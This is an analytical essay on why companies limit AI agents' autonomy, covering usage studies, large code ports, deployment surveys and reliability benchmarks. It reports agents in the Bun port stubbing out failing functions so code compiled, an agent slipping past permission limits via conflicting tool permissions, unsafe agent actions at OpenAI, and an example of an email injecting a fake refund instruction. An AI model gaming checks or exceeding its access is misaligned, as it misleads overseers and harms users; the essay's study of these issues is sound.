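A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions concern what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions concern which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions.

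The context explanation predicts this division of labour, in which users hand over work that depends on technical skill and keep the choices that depend on their purposes. But users may keep those choices because they want to make them, even where the agent would choose well. Part of the 70 percent is also built in, because every session starts with a user deciding what to ask for.

A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to about ten actions. Claude took about 16 actions per turn where it made more than 80 percent of the planning decisions, and about eight where the user made more than 80 percent of the execution decisions.

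The model also rated how much each user seemed to know about the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. Knowing the task is different from knowing how to program. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert by telling Claude exactly which reconciliation rules the program must follow and catching the case it gets wrong at the end of the month.

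A novice's prompt typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert's. So experts let the agent do more before they stepped in again. But they also gave it more information, and an agent may work longer unattended without making more decisions if the prompt has already settled the important ones.

Success rose with expertise as well. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the model judged that the user had achieved the goal and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code changes or the user's explicit confirmation. Novices met this standard in 15 percent of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher met it in 28 to 33 percent. These figures are low partly because sessions often end without hard evidence. Under the looser standard of at least partial success, novices succeeded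 in 77 percent of sessions and the other users in 91 to 92 percent.

Since everyone was using the same family of agents, differences in per-step reliability between models can't easily explain the gap. The users differed, particularly in how well they could say what was needed. The comparison by occupation supports this explanation. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs had verified successes 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for everyone else. If coding errors were the main obstacle, people who can read code should have had a larger advantage, because they can spot those errors more easily.

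### How far the expertise result can be trusted

Experts may bring different tasks. When Anthropic compared success rates, it partly allowed for this by comparing sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad type of user. Similar adjustments greatly shrink the difference in actions. With work type, task value, month, occupation and model family held constant, each step up the expertise scale adds 9 percent more actions, or 41 percent over the four steps from novice to expert, compared with 140 percent before adjustment. The adjustment may remove too much, since experts can take on more valuable tasks partly because they know how to specify them. Still, most of the gap between five actions and 12 isn't a simple effect of giving the same agent a better-informed user.

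Another problem is that the model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user, so a session that goes wrong because of a confused request tends to be rated as both a novice's and a failure. Another sign was what the user asked Claude to verify, and a user who asks for tests is also more likely to get the passing tests that make a success "verified". This can't be the whole explanation, since the share of sessions without even partial success also fell, from 23 percent for novices to 8 or 9 percent for the rest. Anthropic checked some labels against automatic logs and found code changes in more than 90 percent of the sessions labelled as writing or changing code, but logs can't confirm whether a user is an expert.

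Even if the ratings are right, expertise helps in two ways. The accountant supplies the reconciliation rules, which the agent lacked, and catches the case the agent mishandled, possibly through a slip. When sessions ran into trouble, experts still reached a verified success in 15 percent and novices in 4 percent. Novices gave up on 19 percent of troubled sessions with no code written, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. Better information or better checking could explain these differences.

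Most of the benefit came between novice and intermediate, and experts saw little more. That doesn't fit a strong version of the context explanation in which agents mainly lack the deep knowledge that people gain over years in a job. A working grasp of the problem seems enough for most of what people currently ask Claude Code to do.

The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent over the seven months, which also hints that agents became more reliable and introduced fewer faults. But the study doesn't separate faults that agents introduced from older ones, and the share of sessions spent on writing and data analysis doubled in the same period, so the drop may only reflect new uses.

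### The same models in different organisations

Johnston and colleagues, who include OpenAI employees and paid contractors, studied Codex use up to June 2026. Codex produced 16.5 percent of the combined Codex and ChatGPT output for people with personal accounts, 63.3 percent for people with accounts through their organisations, and 99.8 percent for OpenAI's own staff.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a commentary with the same main title as the paper, reports more of the paper's data on how OpenAI's staff work. It says 10.7 percent of them ran a single agent at a time, and 28.6 percent regularly oversaw five or more. The median worker had agents running for a combined 2.5 hours a day. At the 99th percentile, the combined total was 71 hours a day, equivalent to about three agents working around the clock.

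Johnston and colleagues argue that if model capability alone determined adoption, people with the same model would use it in similar ways. They don't, so adoption must also depend on circumstances such as access to files and systems, managers' expectations, workers' skills, and whether there is a process for reviewing the output. Of these, only access to files is context in the sense used here. OpenAI's staff also have no usage limits and know the tools unusually well. The comparison is therefore good evidence that something besides the model limits use, but it provides little evidence of what that is. It also concerns how much people use agents, which isn't the same as autonomy, since a worker with five agents may still be checking each one every few minutes.

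Codex users are delegating larger tasks than before. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), 25.6 percent of sampled individual users made at least one request in May that would take a person more than eight hours, and 70.2 percent made one that would take more than an hour. The share with an eight-hour request had grown nearly tenfold since the start of the year.

Some of that growth could come from people making more requests. Suppose one request in 100 is for an eight-hour task. A user who makes three requests has a 3 percent chance of asking for at least one such task, while a user who makes 30 has a 26 percent chance. If every user went from three requests to 30, the share who asked for an eight-hour task would rise almost ninefold with no change in the typical request. The figures also count tasks that people asked for, whether or not the agent completed them,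 and a model estimated how long each would take. The Next Web points out that every number comes from OpenAI, which profits if the product looks successful. The same is true of Anthropic and its studies of Claude Code.

### Long runs with an original to copy

Some agents have worked for days or months on very large tasks. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) writes that agents ported about 535,000 lines in 11 days, with up to 64 working at once. He put the cost at about $165,000 and thought three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, and the agents ran on a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

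He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate patterns in Zig into Rust, and had Claude write up the result as a guide. He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code and at least two others looked for faults. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

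The compiler, which translates code into a runnable program, reported about 16,000 errors in the first complete draft. When the full tests first ran on Bun's servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 were failing, and eventually all of them passed on every platform. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they work the same way whatever language Bun is written in. On one platform they make nearly 1.4 million checks. The agents made many errors, but the compiler, tests and reviewers exposed most of them, and the agents could fix them.

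Scope failures occurred even here. When Sumner asked the agents to get every component to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, so the code compiled but those functions no longer did anything. He changed the instructions to have reviewers reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. He spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and adjusting the process. At the peak, the agents saved a change about every five seconds, far too fast for him to approve each one. The agents therefore had a lot of autonomy over individual changes, while he closely supervised the port as a whole.

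After the merge, users and developers found 19 regressions, or things that had worked before and now didn't, about one for every 28,000 lines of the original code. Most were translation mistakes involving code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, an agent had put a necessary operation inside a check that Rust removes from release versions, so the feature worked in testing and broke for users. The agents already had the original code, and more background about Bun wouldn't have helped much.

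GitHub took a more gradual approach when it moved the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the work took about three and a half months and produced more than 800,000 lines. Stephen Toub, the engineer who drove most of it, estimated that it took about $120,000 and three weeks of his own time, and that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. He ported one component at a time while the company kept releasing the product. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) counts 128 sets of changes, averaging more than 6,000 lines each. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that Toub's teammates reviewed the work, though no human read all of the new code.

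Hobbyists have had similar success with video games. 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (October 2026) reports that they use AI to rebuild a game's source code from the finished program, which used to take teams of volunteers years. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026) explains that the work suits agents because software can check the result against the original. Agents have also rewritten Git, and Chacon's *Grit* reports that the new version passes all of the original's tests.

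In all these projects the agents had a working program to copy, which removed both obstacles. They could find out what to build by reading the old code, which answered almost any question about how the software should behave. The old program also served as a verifier, because the new one had to do the same things. Suppose the engineer's company had its whole billing system translated into another programming language. The agent could read in the old code that the system issues credit notes and never alters an invoice. If the agent counted a day twice, the new system would produce a different bill from the old one. We therefore can't tell from these successes whether agents needed the clear scope or the verifier more.

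When an agent translates a program, the original is an imperfect guide to what the new version should do. Engineer's Codex notes that agents tend to miss an old system's hidden behaviour, and that new software is harder because people often discover what it should do by trial and error. A failed translation also does unusually little harm, since the old program keeps running. Anthropic describes the worst case in a large migration as deleting the new version and trying again. A much lower success rate is therefore acceptable in translation than in work where failures do more harm.

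By contrast, the team that built OpenAI's advertising product for ChatGPT had no earlier version to copy. In a talk covered by InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026), OpenAI's Brian Yang said that Codex agents had written all of the product's code, which took six weeks according to the talk's title. The team used several layers of tests, confined the agents to isolated environments and reviewed their changes in batches. Yang still reported sloppy code and unsafe actions by agents. So agents can build something substantial without an earlier version to copy, but here too people supplied tests and decided what the product should do. Those people also worked at OpenAI, where staff know the agents better than almost anyone else.

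## What teams that deploy agents say holds them back

Surveys and interviews, unlike usage records, let the teams that build and run agents explain why they limit them. They often name reliability, but an agent that lacks context also looks unreliable to its owner, so their answers are weaker evidence for the reliability explanation than they seem.

### Ten steps at most

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that run agents and surveyed 306 people who build them. Their main survey results cover only the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. The abstract of the version presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives 86 as the survey's size. Every question was optional, so the headline figures are based on even fewer answers.

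| Finding | Share | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can run at most ten steps before it needs user input | 68% | 41 of 60 |
| The agent can run at most four steps | 47% | 28 of 60 |
| People check the agent's output | 74% | 23 of 31 |
| "Core technical performance" matters most | 38% | 11 of 29 |
| The agent follows a fixed workflow | 80% | 16 of 20 interviewed teams |

The sample leans towards people the researchers could reach through their own networks and at events for agent developers. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and some companies don't let their staff give interviews. Pan and colleagues say the study describes leading practice, not all agent development.

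The answers are also old. The interviews ran from April to November 2025 and the survey from late July to late October. Half of the interviewed teams said they used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or o3. Newer models can complete much longer tasks, so many of those teams may have loosened the limits on their agents, but teams don't automatically do so when a better model comes out. One team kept older models running because newer ones broke the workflows it had built around them.

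The figure of ten steps is a doubtful measure of how much teams restrict their agents, because Pan and colleagues asked how many "steps or cycles" could run before the agent needed input from its user. A customer service agent that looks up an order and replies needs the customer's next message after two steps, even if the team has set no limit. Some teams also cap the number of steps to keep waiting times short.

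Respondents to a follow-up question about what set the limit could choose the complexity of the problem, unpredictability in the agent's planning, or preset limits, or say they didn't know. Missing information, security and legal responsibility were not options.

More often than deployed agents, prototypes and research systems ran for tens of steps or had no limit. Pan and colleagues conclude that teams deliberately tighten control when they deploy an agent. The interviews support this, but the survey compares different systems, so the difference could also arise because the simplest projects are the most likely to reach customers.

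### What "reliability" includes

Pan and colleagues call reliability the top challenge in developing agents. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) goes further, saying that the limits they found exist because current models aren't yet reliable enough to work alone for long.

The survey question doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Respondents ranked five categories by their importance for development and deployment, and the question didn't mention autonomy. The "Core technical performance" category covers robustness and reliability, but also scalability, response time and the use of computing resources, so a respondent whose agent was accurate but slow could reasonably have ranked it first.

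Problems of context mostly fall under another category, "data and model integrity", which includes access to relevant data and changes in how a task is defined. Testing and security fall under "system integration and validation". The published shares imply that about 12 of the 29 people ranked one of these two categories first, while about 11 chose core technical performance, which was still the most common single choice. With only 29 answers, the true share for core technical performance could be anywhere from about 23 to 56 percent, even if the sample were random.

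A clearer question wouldn't have solved the problem, because owners see results before they see causes. Pan and colleagues define reliability as consistent correct behaviour over time, and an agent can fall short of that because it lacks a single rule. Suppose the billing agent corrects every double charge by editing the invoice, which is right only if the invoice hasn't been sent yet. If a quarter of the errors are found after the invoice is sent, the agent will be right three times in four. Its owner would reasonably call it unreliable, although it does the same thing every time and makes no arithmetic mistakes.

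The steps teams take to get an agent working may be more informative than how they label the difficulty. Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, looked at banks, utilities, manufacturers and retailers, and found that success often depended on cleaning up data, documenting processes and improving internal software. Documenting a process directly supplies missing context. Cleaning up data could help with either missing context or unreliability, since an agent may misread a messy record that contains everything it needs. Lorica also warns that most published results come from vendors or from the companies themselves.

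### Insurance approvals and server faults

One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed runs an agent that helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. The agent looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and identifies risks. It does each step by itself but can't change the order. A second model scores how confident it is in each answer. Experts check the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the rest.

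The fixed order protects against an agent that skips the coverage check, whether it forgot the check or never knew it was necessary. The random sample catches some mistakes that the second model was confident about.

This team's hardest problem is checking whether the agent's work was right. It learns of some mistakes only when an approval is delayed or money is lost, and preparing test cases with known answers took months. Slow feedback limits autonomy whatever the agent's real success rate is. A company may need to see hundreds of successes in a row before it can trust an agent to work alone, and if each result takes a month to arrive, it may change the model before it has enough evidence. It also can't correct an agent's misunderstanding until it learns of it.

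Other teams use agents to investigate faults in online services. One agent can read the relevant data and write a bug report, but an engineer decides what to do about it. The team also put a layer of software between the agent and the live system, so the agent can use only the functions the team chose to expose. Six of the 20 teams limited their agents to read-only access.

Read-only access protects equally well against harm from any cause. An agent with more access might restart the wrong server because it mixed up two names, because nobody had told it the server was running payroll, or because an attacker had tricked it. The team can restrict the agent without knowing which of these is most likely, so the restriction is weak evidence about which explanation is right.

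Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely. That agent moved code to a new version of Spark, a system for processing large amounts of data. It worked in an isolated copy, and software compiled and tested the result before it reached the live system. This is a single case, but it resembles long translation projects such as Bun, where agents also had an automatic check and couldn't do much harm.

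Few teams have checks that good. Fifteen of the 20 had no standard set of tasks with expected answers and relied on user feedback or on comparing versions in live use. Pan and colleagues describe 74 percent of surveyed teams as relying primarily on human evaluation, but this is weaker evidence of dependence on people because respondents could select several methods, and about half of them also used a model to judge the output.

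### A sudden fall in trust

The technology news site VentureBeat surveys its readers and panel members about agents every month. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports the August results, from 140 people. Among those whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 56 percent said they let some changes go live on automated checks alone or were preparing to within a year, down from 75 percent in July. Over the same month, the share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 percent.

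About 118 of the August respondents worked at organisations with autonomous agents. If the July group was about as large and both were random samples, a 19-point fall would be very unlikely by chance. But the respondents were two separate groups of volunteers, so the fall may reflect who chose to answer.

The one known difference between the groups doesn't explain the fall. The share of respondents with the final say over AI purchases rose from 44 percent in July to 53 percent in August. In July, these respondents were more willing than the others to go without human approval, so having more of them should have raised the overall figure by about two points. Among them, though, the figure fell from 88 to 61 percent.

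Other results suggest that the groups differed in ways nobody measured. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31 to 59 percent in the same month, and it's unlikely that so many companies adopted new tools that quickly. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reports a similar jump between June and July, when the share that fully trusted automated evaluation nearly tripled.

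VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports that the June figure for unreviewed changes was 66 percent of 157 enterprises. That may include companies with no autonomous agents, and on the same basis the August figure would be 47 percent. A nine-point rise followed by a 19-point fall doesn't establish a trend. Even if the fall was real, the data can't show what caused it, as Plumb notes.

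In August, 32 percent of respondents with autonomous agents already let certain low-risk agents or changes through without human review. This level is more useful to know than the change over time. These respondents were a minority, but the practice had gone well beyond a few experiments.

Of the respondents whose organisations test before deployment, 61 percent said that an agent or other language-model feature had passed the tests and then failed customers at some point in the previous year. The tests may have failed to catch slips or measured the wrong thing. In June, the most common complaint about automated evaluations, from 29 percent of respondents, was that they matched real-world results poorly.

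In July, VentureBeat found that companies that had suffered such a failure were the most likely to remove people from the loop. A company that releases many agents will tend to have more failures and also more reason to automate its approvals, so the finding probably doesn't mean that failures make companies trust agents more.

### Containment or capability

Some surveys attribute agents' limited autonomy to the companies that deploy them rather than to the model. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) reports on a study of 500 enterprises by Infosys, an IT services company, and HfS Research, an advisory firm. Almost 60 percent said that their most advanced agents performed simple, rule-based tasks. Infosys and HfS attribute this to weak governance, limited access to data and unclear accountability, and conclude that "containment,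 not capability, is the current ceiling." Only 16 percent of the enterprises said that their security systems could readily handle threats specific to agents, and 12 percent were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data.

The figures don't cleanly separate containment from capability. A company may refuse an agent access to sensitive data because it expects the agent to misuse the data. Infosys also sells IT services, so it benefits if the obstacle is something companies can pay to fix.

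An earlier survey has the same difficulty. Lichtenberg (2025) reports that 6 percent of companies fully trusted agents to run their core business processes by themselves. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 leaders in July 2025 for this figure, with sponsorship from Amazon Web Services and Workato, which sells automation software. Full trust is a high bar, and respondents could withhold it for any of the reasons discussed here.

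Developers give more specific answers when asked about particular actions. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 98 percent were more willing to grant a read-only request, about 81 percent were more willing when the access had clear boundaries, and 67 percent were less willing when the request didn't fit the task.

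The last answer concerns scope, though a request that doesn't fit may also indicate a slip or an attack. Trust built on experience or on the vendor's reputation mattered to 57 percent, so agents with a better record would probably be given somewhat more freedom. But about 62 percent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56 percent said they would never give it full administrator rights. "Never" is an easy answer in a survey, and some of these people may change their minds. Still, if errors were their only concern, more of them would probably have named a condition for granting these permissions.

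### If the agent were accurate and well informed

Suppose the billing agent made no mistakes and knew every company rule, including the one about credit notes. Reviewing its work would catch no errors, so the effort of review would no longer be a reason to limit the agent. But the company would first have to know that the agent was this good. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by looking at its output, and that thorough testing of multi-step agents is too expensive for most companies that deploy them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate their reliability, which means even a perfect agent would start out under supervision.

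The burden of review can lower or raise an agent's autonomy. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that oversight may be so burdensome that it defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent, in which case a company might not use one. Alternatively, people may stop reviewing properly. One developer complained to Salerno and colleagues that constantly clicking to approve requests cancelled out the time an agent saved. About a third of those surveyed said they had become less careful about requests over time, and a fifth approved them by default. This lax review, rather than good performance, gives agents more autonomy than their settings suggest.

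Little is known about how much work it takes to oversee agents on long tasks. The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), 12 of them from the same company, mostly gave agents small tasks that were easy to check afterwards.

Missing access rights would still limit the agent. It may know that finance issues credit notes in its own system, but it needs an account there. Somebody in the company could grant one in minutes, so this limit comes from the company's decision rather than a weakness in the agent. Lack of access also causes some of the missing context, because the agent can't learn from records it isn't allowed to open. Setting the right permissions can be difficult too. One team interviewed by Pan and colleagues gave its agent the same rights as the employee using it, and found that the agent could get around those limits when tools and documents had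 conflicting permissions.

Perfect reliability would solve only part of the security problem. A customer's email might contain a fake company instruction to send a refund to a stranger's account. A high success rate on ordinary email is weak protection, because an attacker can keep trying new wordings until one works. An agent that always recognised such tricks would remove this danger. The company would still have reason to limit the agent's access, as companies do with honest and competent employees, because anyone who steals an account can do whatever that account permits.

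The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed put output quality ahead of security. They could do this because many of their agents only read data or served the company's own employees. Security may therefore rank low because the agents have little autonomy, and it would matter more to these teams if they let their agents act.

Compliance would still limit agents' autonomy wherever a rule requires a person to approve something, however accurate the agents became. Only five of the 29 people surveyed named "compliance and user trust" as their main concern, and one named "transparency and governance", the category that includes legal responsibility. But most respondents were engineers, and they were describing systems already in use, so the results leave out any project that a company's lawyers stopped before its pilot.

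Legal responsibility would remain too, at least for decisions that somebody may later have to defend. Lorica says DBS Bank uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, while people are responsible for the final analysis. At Duke Energy, agents coordinate simulations for planning the electricity grid, and engineers review the results and make the decisions. Even if the agents never made mistakes, a regulator could still ask the company who had approved the plan. A company might well accept that responsibility for a $20 billing refund without having anyone review it.

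People who work with agents seem to expect a lasting role for themselves. In a survey by Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, respondents said people currently verify 69 percent of agents' decisions. In the long term, they expected a 60/40 split in favour of human involvement for business applications, and an even split for IT and customer support. But they have only worked with agents that make mistakes and miss things, so they may underestimate how much they would delegate to one that didn't.

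## Tests that would tell the explanations apart

Suppose two billing agents attempt the same 100 tasks. Agent A understands every task but sometimes slips, so it has a 70 percent chance of success on each one. Agent B never slips, but 30 of the tasks depend on a fact that nobody gave it, such as the credit-note rule, so it always fails those 30 and always completes the other 70. Both have a pass@1 of 70 percent, but repeated attempts would tell them apart because only Agent B would fail the same 30 tasks every time.

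| Test | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 70% | 70% |
| All five of five attempts succeed | 17% | 70% |
| At least one of five succeeds | 99.8% | 70% |
| Majority vote of five | 84% | 70% |
| One attempt, with the missing fact supplied | 70% | 100% |

The 84 percent is the chance that at least three of five attempts succeed:

10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ = 0.84.

Even two attempts per task would show the difference between the agents. Agent A's two results would differ on about 42 of the 100 tasks, and Agent B's on none. On the corrected measure of outcome consistency that Rabanser and colleagues use, A would score 0.16 and B 1.

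### Guesses that look like slips

Now add Agent C, which never slips but receives only vague requests. Each request has two reasonable readings, and C picks the intended one 70 percent of the time. Its results match A's in every row of the table except the last, where a clear request raises it to 100 percent. Variation between runs therefore doesn't prove that an agent has trouble with execution. (Instructions given in pieces had the same effect on the models that Laban and Hayashi tested.)

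Consistent failure is ambiguous too. An agent that misuses the same accounting library every time will fail the same tasks every time, even if it has all the facts. On an expense task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, the model Doubao scored 0.10 in all three runs, while Qwen scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. *SaaS-Bench* attributes the steady score to a deterministic failure and the swing to randomness, but the scores don't show what either model knew.

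*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how removing information changes the pattern. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version was complete, and the other six left the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. Five models, each running in four agent programs, attempted every version three times. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the work and broke none of the original rules, including any that had been removed from its instructions.

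With complete instructions, 76.5 percent of runs succeeded, and 18 percent of three-run sets had mixed results. When the goal was ambiguous, only 25 percent of runs succeeded, and the share of sets with mixed results rose to 29 percent. Ambiguous context had almost the same effect. These agents became less consistent because they had less information, as Agent C does.

Missing constraints produced the opposite pattern. Agents finished the work in 77.5 percent of runs, about as often as with complete instructions, but every finished run broke a rule they hadn't seen, so no run succeeded. This is a pure example of Agent B. The zero success rate is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice, though. In one published example, the request invited the agent to use any validation material that looked useful, which the removed rule had prohibited.

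Huang and colleagues also estimated how much answers to the agents' questions would have helped. For each run in which an agent asked something, they replaced the result with that agent's average result under complete instructions. Success rose from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2 percent when the constraints were missing. An agent can tell that it has no goal, but it has little reason to ask about a constraint it doesn't know exists.

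### Where real agents fall

Most agents that have been tested repeatedly fall between A and B. On WebArena, a set of 812 website tasks, *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reports an average success rate of 54.8 percent for an agent without memory. The agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts on 65.4 percent of tasks and in all three on 43.3 percent, so its results were mixed on 22 percent. If every task had had the same chance of success, results would have been mixed on 74 percent. About 30 percent of the variation in outcomes therefore came from differences between runs of the same task, and 70 percent from differences between tasks.

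In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) found nearly the same split for 17 models on another benchmark, where about 70 percent of the variation was between different pairings of model and task.

Other agents look more like A. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), which sets planning and optimisation problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 47 of 107 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 14 of them all three times. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a mid-range model five times on each of 32 coding scenarios. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. The researchers chose a model they expected to be unreliable on these tasks, so the split partly reflects that choice.

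A task may be difficult because the agent lacks a skill, lacks a fact or faces a faulty test, so separating difficult tasks from unlucky runs only partly explains why agents fail. But the distinction matters for supervision. Esfandyaridoulabi's team examined programs that predict whether an agent will fail. One predictor used only how often each model failed each task, with no information from the run in progress. On one dataset, it gave failed runs a higher risk than successful ones in 94.5 percent of comparisons. When both runs came from the same model and task, it did no better than chance.

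Monitors that watched the first few steps scored only 50 to 55 percent, where guessing gives 50. In simulations with a fixed budget, stopping doubtful runs early helped only when a monitor reached roughly 84 to 93 percent. If a company has a record of similar tasks, it can therefore decide which tasks to give an agent more easily than it can spot an attempt that is going wrong. Without such a record the choice is harder, and predictors that saw only the text of a coding request and the project's name scored about 60 percent.

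### Crossing information with checking

Repeated runs separate A from B, and extra information separates A from C. An experiment that varied both on the same real tasks would separate all three. The billing company could choose finished tasks whose accepted result it knows, and restore a copy of its systems as they stood before each one. The agent would then attempt every task under four conditions:

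- the ordinary request, with one attempt
- a full brief, with one attempt
- the ordinary request, with a majority vote of five attempts
- a full brief, with a majority vote of five attempts.

A verifier would have to replace the vote in tasks where two correct results can look different, as they usually do in programming. People who know the company should grade the results without knowing which condition produced them.

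Someone with inside knowledge should write the brief, giving the relevant facts and rules but not the solution. The ordinary request should come with a document of irrelevant company facts as long as the brief, since a longer input can change results by itself. The verifier must not reveal what the brief contains. A test that fails whenever an old invoice changes would reveal the credit-note rule to the agent, and the experimenters would mistake a gain in information for a gain in reliability. They can avoid this by having someone write the tests from the ordinary request alone.

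The table gives the success rates each explanation predicts for the same hypothetical agents. In the mixed case, slips and missing facts lower the success rate equally and occur independently.

| Explanation | Request, one attempt | Brief, one attempt | Request, vote | Brief, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability (Agent A) | 70% | 70% | 84% | 84% |
| Context: a fact is missing (Agent B) | 70% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
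| Context: the agent guesses (Agent C) | 70% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| A mixture of slips and missing facts | 70% | 84% | 81% | 97% |
| Habit or accountability | Over 99.5% | Over 99.5% | Over 99.5% | Over 99.5% |

The last row uses the threshold the engineer set earlier for leaving the agent unsupervised. If the agent already meets that threshold when given an ordinary request, and people still review everything, neither slips nor missing facts can explain its limited autonomy.

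Experimenters would also look for an interaction, which means that the benefit of a brief depends on whether there is a vote or a verifier:

interaction = (gain from the brief with checking) − (gain from the brief without it).

For Agent C, the brief adds 30 points to a single attempt but only 16 to a vote, so the interaction is −14. A negative interaction means the two measures partly replace each other. The vote may be making up for guesses, the verifier may be leaking facts, or a clear brief may be preventing slips. In the mixed case the interaction is about +2, because a task succeeds only if the agent both knows the rule and avoids slipping. A much larger positive interaction would be evidence that the agent uses the brief only when something checks its work, which is a failure of context handling.

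Large interactions take fairly few tasks to detect. If each condition used different tasks, detecting an interaction of 14 points at the usual statistical standards would take about 140 tasks per condition, while detecting one of 2 points would take more than 9,000.

### Experiments that come close

The published experiment closest to such a test uses OSWorld, the benchmark of simple jobs on a computer desktop. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) compared the original instructions with clarified ones that spelled out what counted as success. They also let agents retry up to five times, either after learning only that they had failed or after a simulated user told them what had gone wrong. The table gives average success rates.

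| Model | Original | Clarified | Retry, pass or fail only | Retry with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 68.1% | 64.5% | 73.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.1% | 73.2% | 77.4% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 55.5% | 62.3% | 72.7% |

GPT-5 gained more from clearer instructions than from retries alone, Kimi gained more from retries, and Claude gained equally from both. So the balance between the two explanations can differ between models even on identical tasks. With clear instructions, between 27 and 45 percent of runs still failed.

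No condition combined clarified instructions with bare retries, so how the two interact is unknown. The retries also gave agents some information, because an agent that guesses between two readings learns that it chose the wrong one when it is told "failed". The clarifications came from the scoring program, so they may have corrected a mismatch between the wording and the scoring that a real user would not have cared about.

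Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested the role of chance separately by removing the randomness from three smaller models' choice of words. Two models became more consistent and one became less consistent. All three still completed far fewer tasks three times in a row than once.

*Adaptive Multimodal Agents-Based Framework for Automatic Workflow Execution* (2026) did combine context with a verifier, in a smaller experiment that tested an app-operating agent on 100 sample episodes. The agent scored 60.2 percent with an informative record of its earlier actions, but 53.7 percent when a second agent also checked its work. The checker alone added less than a tenth of a point. It sometimes rejected correct actions and threw the agent off course. A bad verifier can thus make checking itself look useless.

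Some tests that gave agents written background count against the context explanation. Many programming teams keep a file of conventions for agents, often called AGENTS.md. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), adding a project's real file never turned a failure into a success for either of two agents. On one borderline task, Claude passed two of three runs without the file and one of three with it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes another experiment in which such files raised costs by about 20 percent without improving success, although the agents followed the files' instructions.

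These results are good evidence that extra background does not always help. They are weaker evidence on whether missing context limits agents, because a general file may not contain the fact a particular task needs. For example, a file that mentioned credit notes would raise the agent's score only if the task involved old invoices and the grader checked what happened to them.

### Competence and recovery

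An experiment can separate two parts of reliability, doing a task and recovering from a fault. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran each business task twice, once normally and once with a fault added partway through. It counted recoveries only where the normal run had succeeded, so an agent that couldn't do the task didn't count as bad at recovering.

In the main experiment, the server carried out an operation, but its confirmation never reached the agent. For example, an agent renewing a subscription sees an error after the customer has already paid, and if it tries again, the customer pays twice. Two small Llama models succeeded in 84 percent of normal runs but recovered in only 47 percent of the cases that counted. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, succeeded in 79 percent of normal runs. With software that repeated failed calls, they recovered in 21 percent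 of cases when the confirmation was lost. They recovered in 78 percent when the fault came before the server acted, so that a repeat was harmless.

This seems to support the reliability explanation, but the agent also didn't know whether the payment had gone through. On four tasks, recovery rose from 43 to 75 percent when software checked for the result before retrying. The retries were also automatic, so part of the failure came from the software around the model rather than the model's judgement.

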